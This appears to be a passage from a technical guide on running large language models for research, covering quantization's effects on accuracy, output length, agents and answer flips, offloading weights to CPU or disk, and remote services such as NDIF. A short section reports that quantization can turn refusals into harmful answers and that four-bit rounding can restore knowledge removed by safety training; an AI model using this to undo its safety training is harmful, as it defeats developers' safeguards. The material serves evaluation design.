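Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, so rounding errors have more chances to change the outcome. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows results for four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with weights quantized by AWQ.

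| Parameters | Average score in BF16 | Change at 4 bits | Change at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −1.4 | −16.6 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

At three bits, larger models clearly tolerate quantization better. At four bits, the losses are small and show no clear trend with size.

Rounding the activations and the KV cache to four bits along with the weights is riskier. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 12.2 points when all three were rounded with plain MXFP4, and 2.3 points with a more elaborate method. The MXFP4 result is weak evidence about Kimi K3, whose training already included the rounding.

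Quantization lowers scores more on hard questions. With the more elaborate method, the same model lost 4.2 points on AIME problems, 1.4 on a mixed set of mathematics problems and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. A researcher who tests a quantized copy only on an easy benchmark may therefore see no loss.

How a model learned to reason may also affect how much accuracy it loses when quantized. At three bits, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on the AIME problems, while the model of the same size distilled from R1's answers lost 10. This is only one pair of models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro also went through reinforcement learning, so it may lose more accuracy than distilled models do.

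### Longer outputs, higher costs and truncated answers

A quantized model can keep its score but need more tokens to reach it. Liu and colleagues found little change in output length at four bits but longer outputs at three. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase even at four bits. Qwen3-30B generated 4% to 14% more reasoning tokens with three of the methods tested and 43% more with simple round-to-nearest. At three bits the increase was 19% to 60%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B generated almost four times as many tokens with the worst method.

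In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. After three-bit AWQ quantization, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the quantized model had reached the correct solution while reasoning but had not given it as its final answer. The unquantized model did this in 19 of its 72 wrong answers.

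Making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average, usually without reducing accuracy. This may help someone who just wants a model that is cheap to run, but in an evaluation it makes the model differ from the released one in another way.

Extra tokens can cancel the speed gained from smaller weights. If a four-bit copy generates tokens 1.3 times as fast as the original but its answers are 10% longer, the whole job runs only 1.18 times as fast. If its answers are 43% longer, the job takes 10% more time than with the original. Lian and colleagues measured a small slowdown of this kind with Qwen3-4B, which took 292 seconds to complete one benchmark in INT4 and 285 seconds in BF16.

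Longer outputs can also lower the score because answers that reach the token limit are cut off. Liu and colleagues capped answers at 32,768 tokens, as did the tests of quantized DeepSeek models. If every answer becomes 10% longer, those that originally took more than about 29,800 tokens no longer fit. If the original model gave 30 correct answers of that length in a test of 1,000 questions, the quantized copy would lose three percentage points, even if it could have solved all 30 problems with a higher limit. Rerunning only the truncated answers with a higher limit shows how much of a loss comes from the cap.

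### Long inputs and less-used languages

Kurtić and colleagues tested long inputs with RULER, a benchmark in which a model must find and combine facts in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 70B model scored 83.3 in BF16, 83.0 in FP8 and 82.2 in INT4. The 8B model lost 1.7 points in INT4 and nothing in FP8. They did not run RULER on the 405B model because it would have cost too much.

An average over all lengths can hide a loss at the longest ones. If a test uses six lengths and the quantized copy loses six points at only one of them, the average falls by one point. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) avoids this problem with a statistical model that uses the format, the text length and their interaction to predict whether each answer on RULER is correct. The interaction shows whether the loss from quantization grows with length.

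In other languages, the effect of quantization depends on the size of the model. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) evaluates five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 55 language pairs. The larger models still translated most pairs well at low precision. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters got worse, especially on languages with little training text, and some could no longer translate those languages into English.

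In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) found that quantizing Llama 3.3 70B did not harm its performance significantly more in Norwegian than in English. It also made no significant difference whether the calibration text, which the software uses to decide which weights get more bits, was in English, Norwegian or Malayalam. However, they tested the quantized copies only in English and Norwegian, and Norwegian is far from the hardest case.

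At three bits, a quantized model's accuracy can depend heavily on the calibration text. Lian and colleagues' GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B averaged 28% accuracy when calibrated on Wikipedia text and 65% when calibrated on the original model's own reasoning on mathematics problems.

### Agents that recover from their errors

An agent works through a task in many steps, often by calling software tools, and can correct some of its mistakes before the benchmark scores the result. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested quantized agents on simulated customer-service tasks. Gemma-4-31B succeeded in 66.7% of telecom episodes in BF16 and 65.4% in INT4, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

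The benchmark allows ten failed calls per episode, so the agent usually had time to recover, and the final score barely reflected the extra failures. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Nearly all the wrong tool names had already appeared in the original model's errors, so quantization had made an existing failure more common.

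The increase was significant in only two of the ten combinations of model and domain tested. At FP8, tool-name errors did not increase for any model in the telecom domain.

Quantization can also change how an agent solves problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter coding model 345 attempts at competition problems. It solved 27 in BF16 and 25 with four-bit AWQ. But the BF16 version solved 17 of its 27 without running any code, while the AWQ version ran code before every correct solution, so a study of tool use would get different results from the two.

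In small agent tests, the ranking of two formats can reverse depending on how they are scored. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compares how 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B recover from tool failures on twenty tasks. With one prompt, the 4-bit copy led by 17.5 points when each copy was scored only on the tasks it could complete without faults, but the 8-bit copy led by 28.3 points when the score covered the whole procedure.

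### Equal scores with different answers

The final score on an ordinary question set can also hide changes in a model's answers. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantization makes 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, the score is still 800.

| | Quantized copy right | Quantized copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 760 | 40 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 160 |

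The original model and its quantized copy both score 80%, but they differ on 8% of the questions. Quantization changed 5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers are plausibly less stable because the model usually has lower confidence in them. Lotfi and colleagues found that quantization changes the token probabilities most where the original model's confidence is already low.

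*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) named these changes "flips" and found that 5% or more of the answers could flip while accuracy changed by 2% or less. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of flipped answers was 12%, and the median change in score was 2.2 points. For newer compressed copies of Llama 3.1 from a single vendor, the medians were 4.8% and 0.9 points.

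In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two scores were equal, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Flips also make an equal score weaker evidence that two versions are equally accurate. In the example, the difference between the two counts of 40 has a standard error of about √80, or 9 questions, so the copy's true accuracy could be almost two points higher or lower than the original's. Singh estimates that it typically takes 2,164 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, to show that two versions differ by less than two points, and 8,656 to show that they differ by less than one. Finding "no significant difference" on a smaller test, as in the Norwegian and coding results above, is weak evidence that the versions are the same.

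Some answers would also flip between two runs of the original model, especially with random sampling, so a researcher has to compare the number of flips after quantization with the number between runs of the original. Moderate flipping may not matter if the study only needs an average score. It matters more if the study examines which tasks the model fails or selects particular answers for closer inspection.

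Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated, in the statistical sense, if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability should be correct. A quantized copy can pick the same answers as the original with different probabilities, so research on confidence needs a separate comparison of the two models' calibration.

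### Rare failures and safety tests

Flips in opposite directions can cancel out only if there are enough of both right and wrong answers to flip. Suppose a model refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful requests, and quantization turns four of the refusals into harmful answers. At most one failure can flip back, so the number of failures rises from one to four or five. The refusal rate falls from 99.9% to 99.6% or 99.5%, which would count as no change on most benchmarks. But at the same rates, failures over a million harmful requests would rise from 1,000 to at least 4,000.

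A test of ordinary size will often miss a change in the rate of a rare failure. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 requests will produce no failures 37% of the time. If quantization doubles the rate, the test will still produce none 14% of the time. Detecting the doubling with 80% probability takes about 23,500 requests to each version of the model. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests with no failures.

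Jang and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-27B's calls to unavailable tools rose from 0.26% to 1.21% of all calls with INT4 quantization, while its success rate did not change significantly. The smaller Qwen-3.5-9B showed no such increase. Rare failures therefore need to be tested in each model, since quantization does not always make them more common.

The benchmarks above mostly measure ability rather than refusals. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression weakened safety-related behaviour, but that general finding doesn't establish the failure rate of a particular quantized copy of Llama or K3. Refusal tests should also include harmless requests, because a copy that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones.

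Quantization can undo some safety training. Researchers have reported that rounding a model's weights to four bits can restore knowledge that developers had tried to remove. A likely reason is that the removal changes many weights only slightly. If four-bit values are 0.10 apart and the training moves a weight from 0.04 to 0.03, both values round to zero, and the rounded copy loses the change. A test of the 16-bit model can then correctly show that the knowledge is gone, while a four-bit copy still outputs it.

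### Which formats have support

The table lists the formats for which the studies above found little loss, and the largest model in those tests.

| Kind of evaluation | Formats with support | Largest model tested | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, chat and short programs | FP8 and careful 4-bit versions | 671 billion parameters | Flips, if individual answers matter |
| Long reasoning | 8-bit and careful 4-bit versions | 671 billion | Output length and truncated answers |
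| Long inputs | FP8; 4-bit weights with a small loss | 70 billion | Results at the longest lengths |
| Less-used languages | 4-bit versions of large models, for most languages | 70 billion | Each language studied |
| Agents | FP8; 4-bit for the final score only | 35 billion | Errors at each step |
| Refusals and other rare failures | None on the basis of average scores | – | The exact copy, with thousands of prompts |

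Larger models appear to tolerate quantization better mainly at three bits and in languages with little training text. The pattern has exceptions even at four bits. In Mehboob and colleagues' tests, the largest model (32 billion parameters) also had the largest drop, at about three points, although the drop was not statistically significant.

K3's released experts already use four bits, so a smaller copy has to use three or fewer. QuantTrio's 2.5-bit copy uses fewer bits for the experts than the average in either of the two-bit DeepSeek versions. V3 scored almost nine points lower in one of those versions, while R1 scored less than one point lower in the other, so K3's size alone is not a good reason to trust QuantTrio's copy.

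## Keeping weights in ordinary memory or on disk

A researcher who wants to use the released weights rather than a smaller copy can store them outside the GPU. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, put the price of ordinary server memory at about $3 per gigabyte, compared with $30 for the memory on data-centre GPUs. Offloading saves GPU memory but takes more time. The software can move each layer to the GPU when it is needed, which works for any model. For an MoE model, it can also keep the experts in ordinary memory and run them on the CPU.

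### Moving one layer at a time

Hugging Face's Accelerate library uses hooks to copy a layer's weights to the GPU just before the layer runs and remove them just after, according to the *Accelerate documentation*. Weights on disk pass through ordinary memory on the way. In the Transformers library, the option `device_map="auto"` turns this on, and the disk holds whatever doesn't fit in the GPUs and ordinary memory combined.

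The GPU then needs room for only a layer or two, plus the activations. *ZeRO-Inference* (2022) describes a similar method from Microsoft's DeepSpeed and estimates that it reduces the GPU memory needed for a 530-billion-parameter model from 1 TB to 10 GB.

Each pass through Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 has to move 810 GB of weights. A PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 GB per second in each direction (the usual figure of 128 GB counts both directions), so moving the weights from memory takes about 13 seconds. Reading them from a disk at 7 GB per second takes almost two minutes. Every new token needs another pass, so a 1,000-token answer would take 3.5 hours from memory and 32 hours from disk. Real transfers are usually somewhat slower than these nominal speeds.

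Several GPUs can share the loading of weights if each has its own link to ordinary memory. In ZeRO-Inference, each GPU fetches a different part of a layer, and the GPUs then exchange the parts over their faster direct connections. With four links to memory, loading all of Llama's weights once would take about 3.2 seconds.

### How many tokens one pass can serve

Moving a layer takes equally long for one token and for ten thousand. Computing takes about two operations per active parameter and token, so with enough tokens the computation becomes the slower part. If the software loads the next layer while the GPU works on the current one, a pass takes roughly

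$$T = \max\left(\frac{W}{B},\ \frac{2 P_a N}{F}\right)$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights, $B$ the speed of the link, $P_a$ the number of active parameters, $N$ the number of tokens and $F$ the operations per second. This leaves out the attention between tokens, which is small for short texts.

At 400 trillion operations per second, a cautious figure for an H100, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 2 milliseconds to process one token. Computation therefore takes longer than moving the weights when a batch exceeds about 6,300 tokens. This threshold is the same for every dense model in BF16, since both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters. With a 7 GB/s disk, the threshold rises to about 57,000 tokens.

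An MoE model has a higher threshold because the software has to move nearly all the experts for a large batch, while each token needs little computation.

| Model as released | Weights | Moving them at 64 GB/s | Tokens at which computing takes longer | Computing a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 13 s | 6,300 | 34 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 10 s | 57,000 | 3 min |
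| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 24 s | 47,000 | 9 min |

Wang and colleagues built such a system for DeepSeek-V3 with an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, and report that computation becomes the bottleneck at about 50,000 tokens. They measured up to 1,200 prompt tokens per second, or 14 minutes for a million tokens, which is slower than the table suggests. The times in the last column are therefore lower limits.

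### Running a fixed dataset layer by layer

Accelerate takes one batch through all the layers and then starts again with the next, so it moves the whole model once per batch. If the inputs are known in advance, the software can instead take every input through one layer before loading the next:

```
x = embed(all texts)
for each of the 126 layers:
    load the layer's weights
    for each batch of texts:
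        x[batch] = layer(x[batch])
    save x, if this layer is part of the study
    delete the layer's weights
scores = output_matrix(normalize(x))
```

The software now moves the 810 GB of weights only once, however large the dataset is. Between layers it stores one vector per token, which takes 33 GB for a million tokens with Llama. These vectors should stay in ordinary memory, because writing them to disk and reading them back at every layer would move 8.3 TB. Each batch has to contain whole texts so that every token can attend to the ones before it.

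This order suits activation collection particularly well, because the residual stream for the whole dataset is already in memory after each layer. It also suits activation patching. Patching each of 20 tokens at each of 126 layers and reading the next-token probabilities takes 2,520 runs of 20 tokens, or about 50,000 tokens, which the GPU can compute in under two minutes.

Writing this loop takes some work, and the gain over Accelerate can be modest. With batches of 8,000 tokens, a million tokens need 125 passes. If Accelerate spends 13 seconds moving the weights and then 16 seconds computing in each pass, the job takes an hour, compared with 34 minutes for the loop. With the weights on disk, Accelerate takes about four and a half hours, so the loop helps most when the model doesn't fit in ordinary memory.

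Keeping weights in ordinary memory or on disk also lets people calibrate a quantized copy of a large model with few GPUs. vLLM's *Quantizing Big Models with HF Accelerate* gives Llama 405B as an example.

For Kimi K3, the loop would have to keep up to nine vectors per token between layers, or 130 GB for a million tokens.

### Generating many answers at once

Text generation can also use each pass through the weights for many texts at once. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) ran OPT-175B, a dense model from 2022, on a 16 GB GPU with 208 GB of ordinary memory and a disk that read about 2 GB per second. FlexGen loads a layer, computes that layer's part of the next token for a block of 256 texts, and then loads the next layer. It produced 0.69 tokens per second in total, compared with 0.01 for Accelerate and DeepSpeed, which kept the KV cache on the GPU and had room for only one or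 two texts at a time.

The KV cache limits the size of the block. For 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each to 200-token prompts, Llama's cache reaches 619 GB. The weights and cache together need 1.4 TB of ordinary memory. The passes over the weights take 3.5 hours, and moving the cache to the GPU at each step adds about an hour and a half. FlexGen can avoid most of this transfer time by computing attention on the CPU, so that the cache stays in ordinary memory. Generating a million tokens in five hours works out to about 55 per second, which is acceptable for an evaluation that runs overnight. But this estimate assumes well-tuned software, and Sheng and colleagues tested only OPT models.

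GPU memory is often better used for larger batches than for holding part of the weights. In DeepSpeed's tests with a 30-billion-parameter model on one 32 GB GPU, keeping all the weights in ordinary memory gave 43 tokens per second, over 1.3 times the speed reached with a third or more of them on the GPU.

### Letting the CPU compute the experts

For a single conversation, moving weights to the GPU is always slow. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *KTransformers* that a CPU can read its own memory much faster than send data to a GPU. Their server with two Intel Xeon processors reads 440 GB per second from memory, while its older PCIe 4.0 link carries 32 GB per second. Their software, KTransformers, therefore leaves the experts in ordinary memory and sends the token's vector to the CPU. In DeepSeek-V3, that vector takes 14 KB, while the eight experts chosen in one layer take about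 350 MB in FP8.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so in FP8 a machine has to read 37 GB for each token. At 500 GB per second, a CPU working alone could produce at most about 13 tokens per second.

A GPU raises this limit by taking over the parts that every token uses. Chen and colleagues put 17 billion parameters on the GPU, including the attention layers and shared experts, and 654 billion on the CPU. The CPU reads only the chosen experts, about 20 GB per token, which takes 41 milliseconds at 500 GB per second. Wang and colleagues measured about 0.35 milliseconds per layer for attention on the GPU, or 21 milliseconds for all 61 layers. The GPU and CPU mostly take turns, because each layer needs the result of the one before, so the two times add up to about 62 milliseconds per token, or 16 tokens per second.

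llama.cpp, a widely used C++ program for running models on ordinary computers, offers the same split. noze's *KTransformers*, a blog post, describes its `--override-tensor` option, which lets the user choose which matrices stay on the CPU.

Long prompts are harder for the CPU because processing thousands of tokens at once takes far more arithmetic than generating one. KTransformers reaches about 500 prompt tokens per second with four-bit DeepSeek-V3, using special matrix instructions on Intel processors. Wang and colleagues instead switch to layer streaming for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens and run the computation on the GPU. With two RTX 5090s, they processed over 1,800 tokens per second.

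The best choice can also differ between experts in the same layer. One DeepSeek-V3 expert takes about 0.7 milliseconds to move over a 64 GB/s link. In that time, a CPU running at the 21 trillion operations per second that Chen and colleagues measured on one processor could process about 170 tokens with that expert. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) presents Apex, an extension of KTransformers that makes this comparison for each expert while the model runs.

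Batching helps much less on a CPU than on GPUs. The model uses different experts for different texts, so in a small batch, each added text makes the CPU read more weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, running six texts at once gave only 1.6 times the total speed of running one.

### Measured speeds

The table lists speeds for generating a single text. Chen and colleagues measured the BF16 result, and Wang and colleagues measured the results for FP8 and Q4_K_M, one of llama.cpp's four-bit formats.

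| Model | Format | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | BF16 | Two Xeon 8452Y, 2 TB of memory, one A100 (40 GB) | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | FP8 | Two EPYC 9355, 1.15 TB, RTX 5090 | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | FP8 | Same | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Q4_K_M | Same | 28 (KTransformers: 22; ik_llama.cpp: 14) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4-bit | One EPYC 9175F, one GPU | 22.5 |
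| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Q4_K_S | One EPYC 9175F, 768 GB | 10–13 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Q2_K | 768 GB, two RTX 5090s | about 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Not given | Threadripper PRO, 512 GB, two RTX 6000s | 0.23 |

The FP8 results matter most for research, because Wang and colleagues ran the released weights of very large models on a machine with consumer GPUs. The machine's memory has a nominal speed of 1,228 GB per second, well above that of most servers, and they expect generation speed to fall roughly in proportion to memory speed. Text length made little difference to generation speed, and DeepSeek-R1 still generated about 20 tokens per second at 32,000 tokens.

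The other results are less certain. The Qwen and Kimi K2.5 speeds come from *Qwen3.5-397B IQ4_NL Measured* and *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5*, both on a personal test site. The K3 speeds are second-hand, from Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* and *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*.

The slow K3 runs are plausible, though. K3 takes about 920 GB at Q2_K's nominal 2.6 bits per parameter. The faster machine has 832 GB, including GPU memory, so it probably read some experts from disk, and the slower machine may have read most of them from disk. The experts for one token take about 26 GB as released, so reading them at 7 GB per second would give 0.27 tokens per second. A hybrid setup is only useful if the experts fit in ordinary memory.

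K3 also needs more GPU memory than DeepSeek-V3. By the earlier estimate, the parts that every token uses take about 111 GB in their released format, too much for two RTX 5090s. With those parts on two 80 GB H100s and the experts in memory that can be read at 500 GB per second, K3 could reach at most about 12 tokens per second.

*Kimi K3 GGUF*, an individual's upload for llama.cpp, includes a version labelled "lossless" that takes up 1,453.9 GiB. That is 1,561 GB, the same size as Moonshot AI's checkpoint, which supports the label but doesn't prove it. The uploader compares this version with much smaller ones by perplexity, but on only about 6,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The lossless version's perplexity is 1.35, so low that the model may have memorized the text, which makes the text a poor test of what the smaller versions lose.

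### Which setups change the model

Keeping weights in ordinary memory or on disk doesn't change their values. With layer streaming, the GPU multiplies the same numbers as it would if all the weights were in its own memory, and only the order of additions may differ from a run on several GPUs. But many offloading packages also approximate the model to make it faster.

| Setup | What changes |
|---|---|
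| Accelerate, ZeRO-Inference, FlexGen with its approximations off | Order of additions |
| FlexGen with compression | Weights and KV cache rounded to 4 bits |
| FlexGen with sparse attention | 90% of the attention values ignored |
| Wang and colleagues' FP8 system | 16-bit activations in the experts while generating |
| KTransformers with the `AMXINT4` option | CPU experts rounded to 4 bits |
| KTransformers with expert deferral | Some experts' output arrives one layer late |
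| llama.cpp with Q4_K_M | Experts rounded to between 4 and 6 bits, their inputs to 8 |

Expert deferral is the strangest of these. DeepSeek-V3 chooses eight experts per layer, and the CPU normally has to finish all of them before the GPU can start the next layer. With deferral, the next layer starts when the highest-scoring experts are done, and the others add their output one layer later. If $I_k$ is the input to the experts in layer $k$, the layer's output becomes

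$$O_k = I_k + S_k(I_k) + R_k^{\text{now}}(I_k) + R_{k-1}^{\text{late}}(I_{k-1})$$

where $S$ stands for the shared experts and $R$ for the chosen ones. The first and last layers differ slightly. Deferring three experts made DeepSeek-V3 33% faster.

Chen and colleagues found that deferring six of the eight experts lowered the average score on LiveBench, a set of varied tasks, by only 0.5%, while leaving them out entirely lowered it by 13.3%. Deferral may be acceptable for evaluating average ability, but it is not acceptable for interpretability, because the residual stream after a layer lacks part of what that layer computed, and the next attention block works from this incomplete vector. KTransformers also defers experts only during generation, so if a researcher generates a trace with deferral and replays it as a prompt, the replayed activations are not the ones that produced the text.

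An inference package can use the released weights and still defer experts. The launch command in *Kimi K2 Thinking Native*, a KTransformers guide, loads Moonshot AI's own INT4 weights but allows one deferred expert per token. Researchers should set the number of deferred experts to zero.

A model's label can also hide quantization. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports 87.6 output tokens per second over 1,000 requests to DeepSeek-R1, using eight L20 GPUs and a Xeon processor. The served model is named "DeepSeek-R1-0528-FP8", but the command sets the CPU experts to INT4. It also places 200 of each layer's 256 experts on the GPUs. These would take about 510 GB in FP8, and the eight L20s have only 384 GB in total, so the GPU experts must also be stored at less than 8 bits per weight.

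Models are becoming easier to run in the formats they were released in. The *KTransformers* project page lists native BF16 and FP8 support since January 2026. *Running DeepSeek-V4-Flash with SGLang and KT-Kernel* describes how to split that model's released MXFP4 experts between a CPU and one RTX 5090, and lists at least 256 GB of ordinary memory as a requirement.

Even then, the CPU may round differently from a GPU. Ordinary server CPUs can't multiply FP8 numbers, so Wang and colleagues' software expands the weights to BF16 and multiplies them by 16-bit activations. A GPU running DeepSeek-V3 normally rounds the activations to FP8 first. Their system scored between 0.3 and 1.2 points below the official results on four benchmark comparisons. They attribute this to small differences in settings, which is plausible, but they didn't run the same test on GPUs alone, and their system scored lower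 in all four comparisons.

### Which studies suit offloading

Layer streaming suits studies that process known text in large batches. These include collecting activations for probes, scoring multiple-choice questions by token probabilities, replaying saved traces, and patching activations to see the effect on the next token. Accelerate works with ordinary PyTorch models, so researchers can usually add hooks in the normal way. Code that reads a weight matrix directly has to load it first, because the matrix is on the GPU only while its layer runs. Computing gradients requires other software, because Accelerate's offloading supports only forward passes.

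Keeping weights in ordinary memory also works well for reference runs. A group that works with a four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B could process 500 prompts of 1,000 tokens each with the BF16 original in about half an hour, using one H100 and 1 TB of ordinary memory.

Computing the experts on the CPU suits work on one or a few texts at a time, such as reading long answers, developing prompts or following a single agent. Small evaluations are also possible. A thousand questions with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each would take a little over three days at the 35 tokens per second that Wang and colleagues' system reaches with six texts at once, or 29 days at 4 tokens per second, the speed reported for the two-bit K3.

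Hybrid engines are less convenient for reading activations. KTransformers replaces the MoE blocks with its own modules and records the whole generation step as one CUDA graph, so ordinary PyTorch hooks don't work during generation. llama.cpp has no PyTorch modules to hook. It is easier to save the generated text and run it through the model again with layer streaming, provided both runs use the released weights and deferral is off.

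Neither method suits steering experiments that need thousands of long answers, or training an SAE on billions of tokens. The main problem for the SAE is computation. Running a billion tokens through Llama 3.1 405B would take one H100 over three weeks, even without the time spent moving weights.

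## Running experiments on someone else's machines

Offloading still needs a machine that can store the whole model, and it is too slow for studies that generate thousands of long answers. A researcher can instead send the experiment to a machine that already has the weights loaded. These arrangements differ mainly in how much of the model's computation the researcher can access.

| Arrangement | What the researcher sends | What comes back | Where an intervention runs |
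|---|---|---|---|
| Research service (NDIF) | Prompts and a description of the experiment | The values the researcher chose to save | On the service's GPUs, during the model's pass |
| Volunteer network (Petals) | Activations | Activations | On the researcher's own computer |
| Commercial endpoint | Text | Text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens | Nowhere |

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service developed at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use it through NNsight, a Python library that also runs experiments locally.

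### An NDIF request, step by step

In the patching experiment with the Colosseum and the Louvre, the researcher copies one activation from the first sentence into the second. The same experiment runs remotely in six steps, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the system.

1. NNsight downloads the model's configuration and builds an empty copy of it on the researcher's computer. This copy has the right modules and tensor shapes but no weights.
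2. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary PyTorch code. The code doesn't run yet. NNsight records each operation as a node in a graph: read the output of layer 5 at "Colosseum", write it over the output at "Louvre", save the final scores.
3. With the option `remote=True`, NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a plain text format, and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the chosen model. When its turn comes, every GPU process that holds a slice of the model receives the full graph.
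5. The model starts its pass. At layer 5, NDIF gathers the slices of the activation into one complete tensor, applies the researcher's operations, splits the result again and lets the model continue.
6. NDIF stores the saved values, and the researcher's computer downloads them. Everything else disappears.

Step 5 gathers the pieces from different GPUs, so the researcher doesn't have to join them. The graph's one restriction is that an edit can't use a value the model computes later, so copying an activation from layer 60 back into layer 5 takes two passes. NNsight can combine several passes into one request, called a session, and keep values from earlier passes on the server for later ones. A session can also train a probe on the server and return only the trained probe.

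Remote experiments can take much longer when researchers download more data. One vector from each layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 4.1 MB per token, or 41 GB for 10,000 tokens. Downloading that much would take more than 11 minutes over the 60 MB/s connection in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests. Running a probe on the server and returning one score per token would reduce the download to 40 KB.

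### What the speed tests measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on their own node of four H100s, using activation patching on one batch of 32 short sentences.

| Model | Time to load, own node | Time to set up, NDIF | Patching, own node | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

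A single experiment on the 70B model took about 3 seconds in total on NDIF, compared with 46 on the private node. NDIF was faster only because it skipped loading the model, and each patching run took longer than on the private node. The total times would be equal after about 114 runs on the 70B model, or eight on the 8B model. In a second series of experiments, with models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, sending the request and fetching the result added between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds.

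The largest model in these tests has 70 billion parameters. Larger models take longer to load, so skipping that step saves more time. Kimi K3, for example, took 13 minutes to start on 16 H200s.

The comparison also excludes time spent waiting behind other users. NDIF let users share a loaded model by running their requests one after another. In a load test with up to 100 simulated users on one GPU, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. If 100 people sent the 70B patching task at the same moment, the last would wait more than three minutes. NDIF's developers planned to combine several users' requests in one pass, but the tested version didn't.

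### Petals

Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2023, spread a model over volunteers' computers. Each computer held some of the layers, and a request passed from one computer to the next until it had gone through every layer. Ordinary text generation needed no special service, and a group without a large GPU could still use a large model.

Changing activations was slower on Petals because it ran no experiment code on the volunteers' machines. The researcher's computer had to download the activations at the chosen layer, change them and send them back. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B take up 33 MB. Patching every layer in turn would transfer 8.3 GB in total, which would take more than two minutes at 60 MB/s, while NDIF could return a single number for each test. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of both systems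 on the same hardware and found that they ran plain inference at similar speeds, but that NDIF was much faster at patching.

A volunteer network also makes it hard to confirm that the intended model ran, because the result depends on every participant having loaded the right weights at the right precision. Each participant also receives activations that may reveal the prompt.

### What NDIF and eDIF host

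In April 2026, NDIF's web page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama 3.1 405B, two much smaller language models and an image generator, and offered to deploy other models on demand. NDIF's *Get Started* page that year also mentioned DeepSeek-R1 models. Neither list was complete, but *Get Started* pointed to a status page with the full list. A model deployed on demand presumably has to be loaded first, so the first request to a large one could take minutes.

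Neither list includes a model with a trillion parameters, partly because of the hardware. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes GPU nodes with H200s and A40s on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. K3 would occupy 16 H200s for as long as it stayed loaded, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B needs in BF16.

Access is free, but NDIF says users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation of an independent probing tool, describes the service as open only to users based in the US. NDIF's own wording is the better guide, and it lets European groups gain access through joint projects with US collaborators.

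*Get Started* doesn't specify the precision of the hosted models or any limit on request size. Readers can't infer the precision from the hardware either. The full R1 fits on eight H200s in its released FP8 format, but a service built on ordinary PyTorch code might convert it to BF16 and use two nodes.

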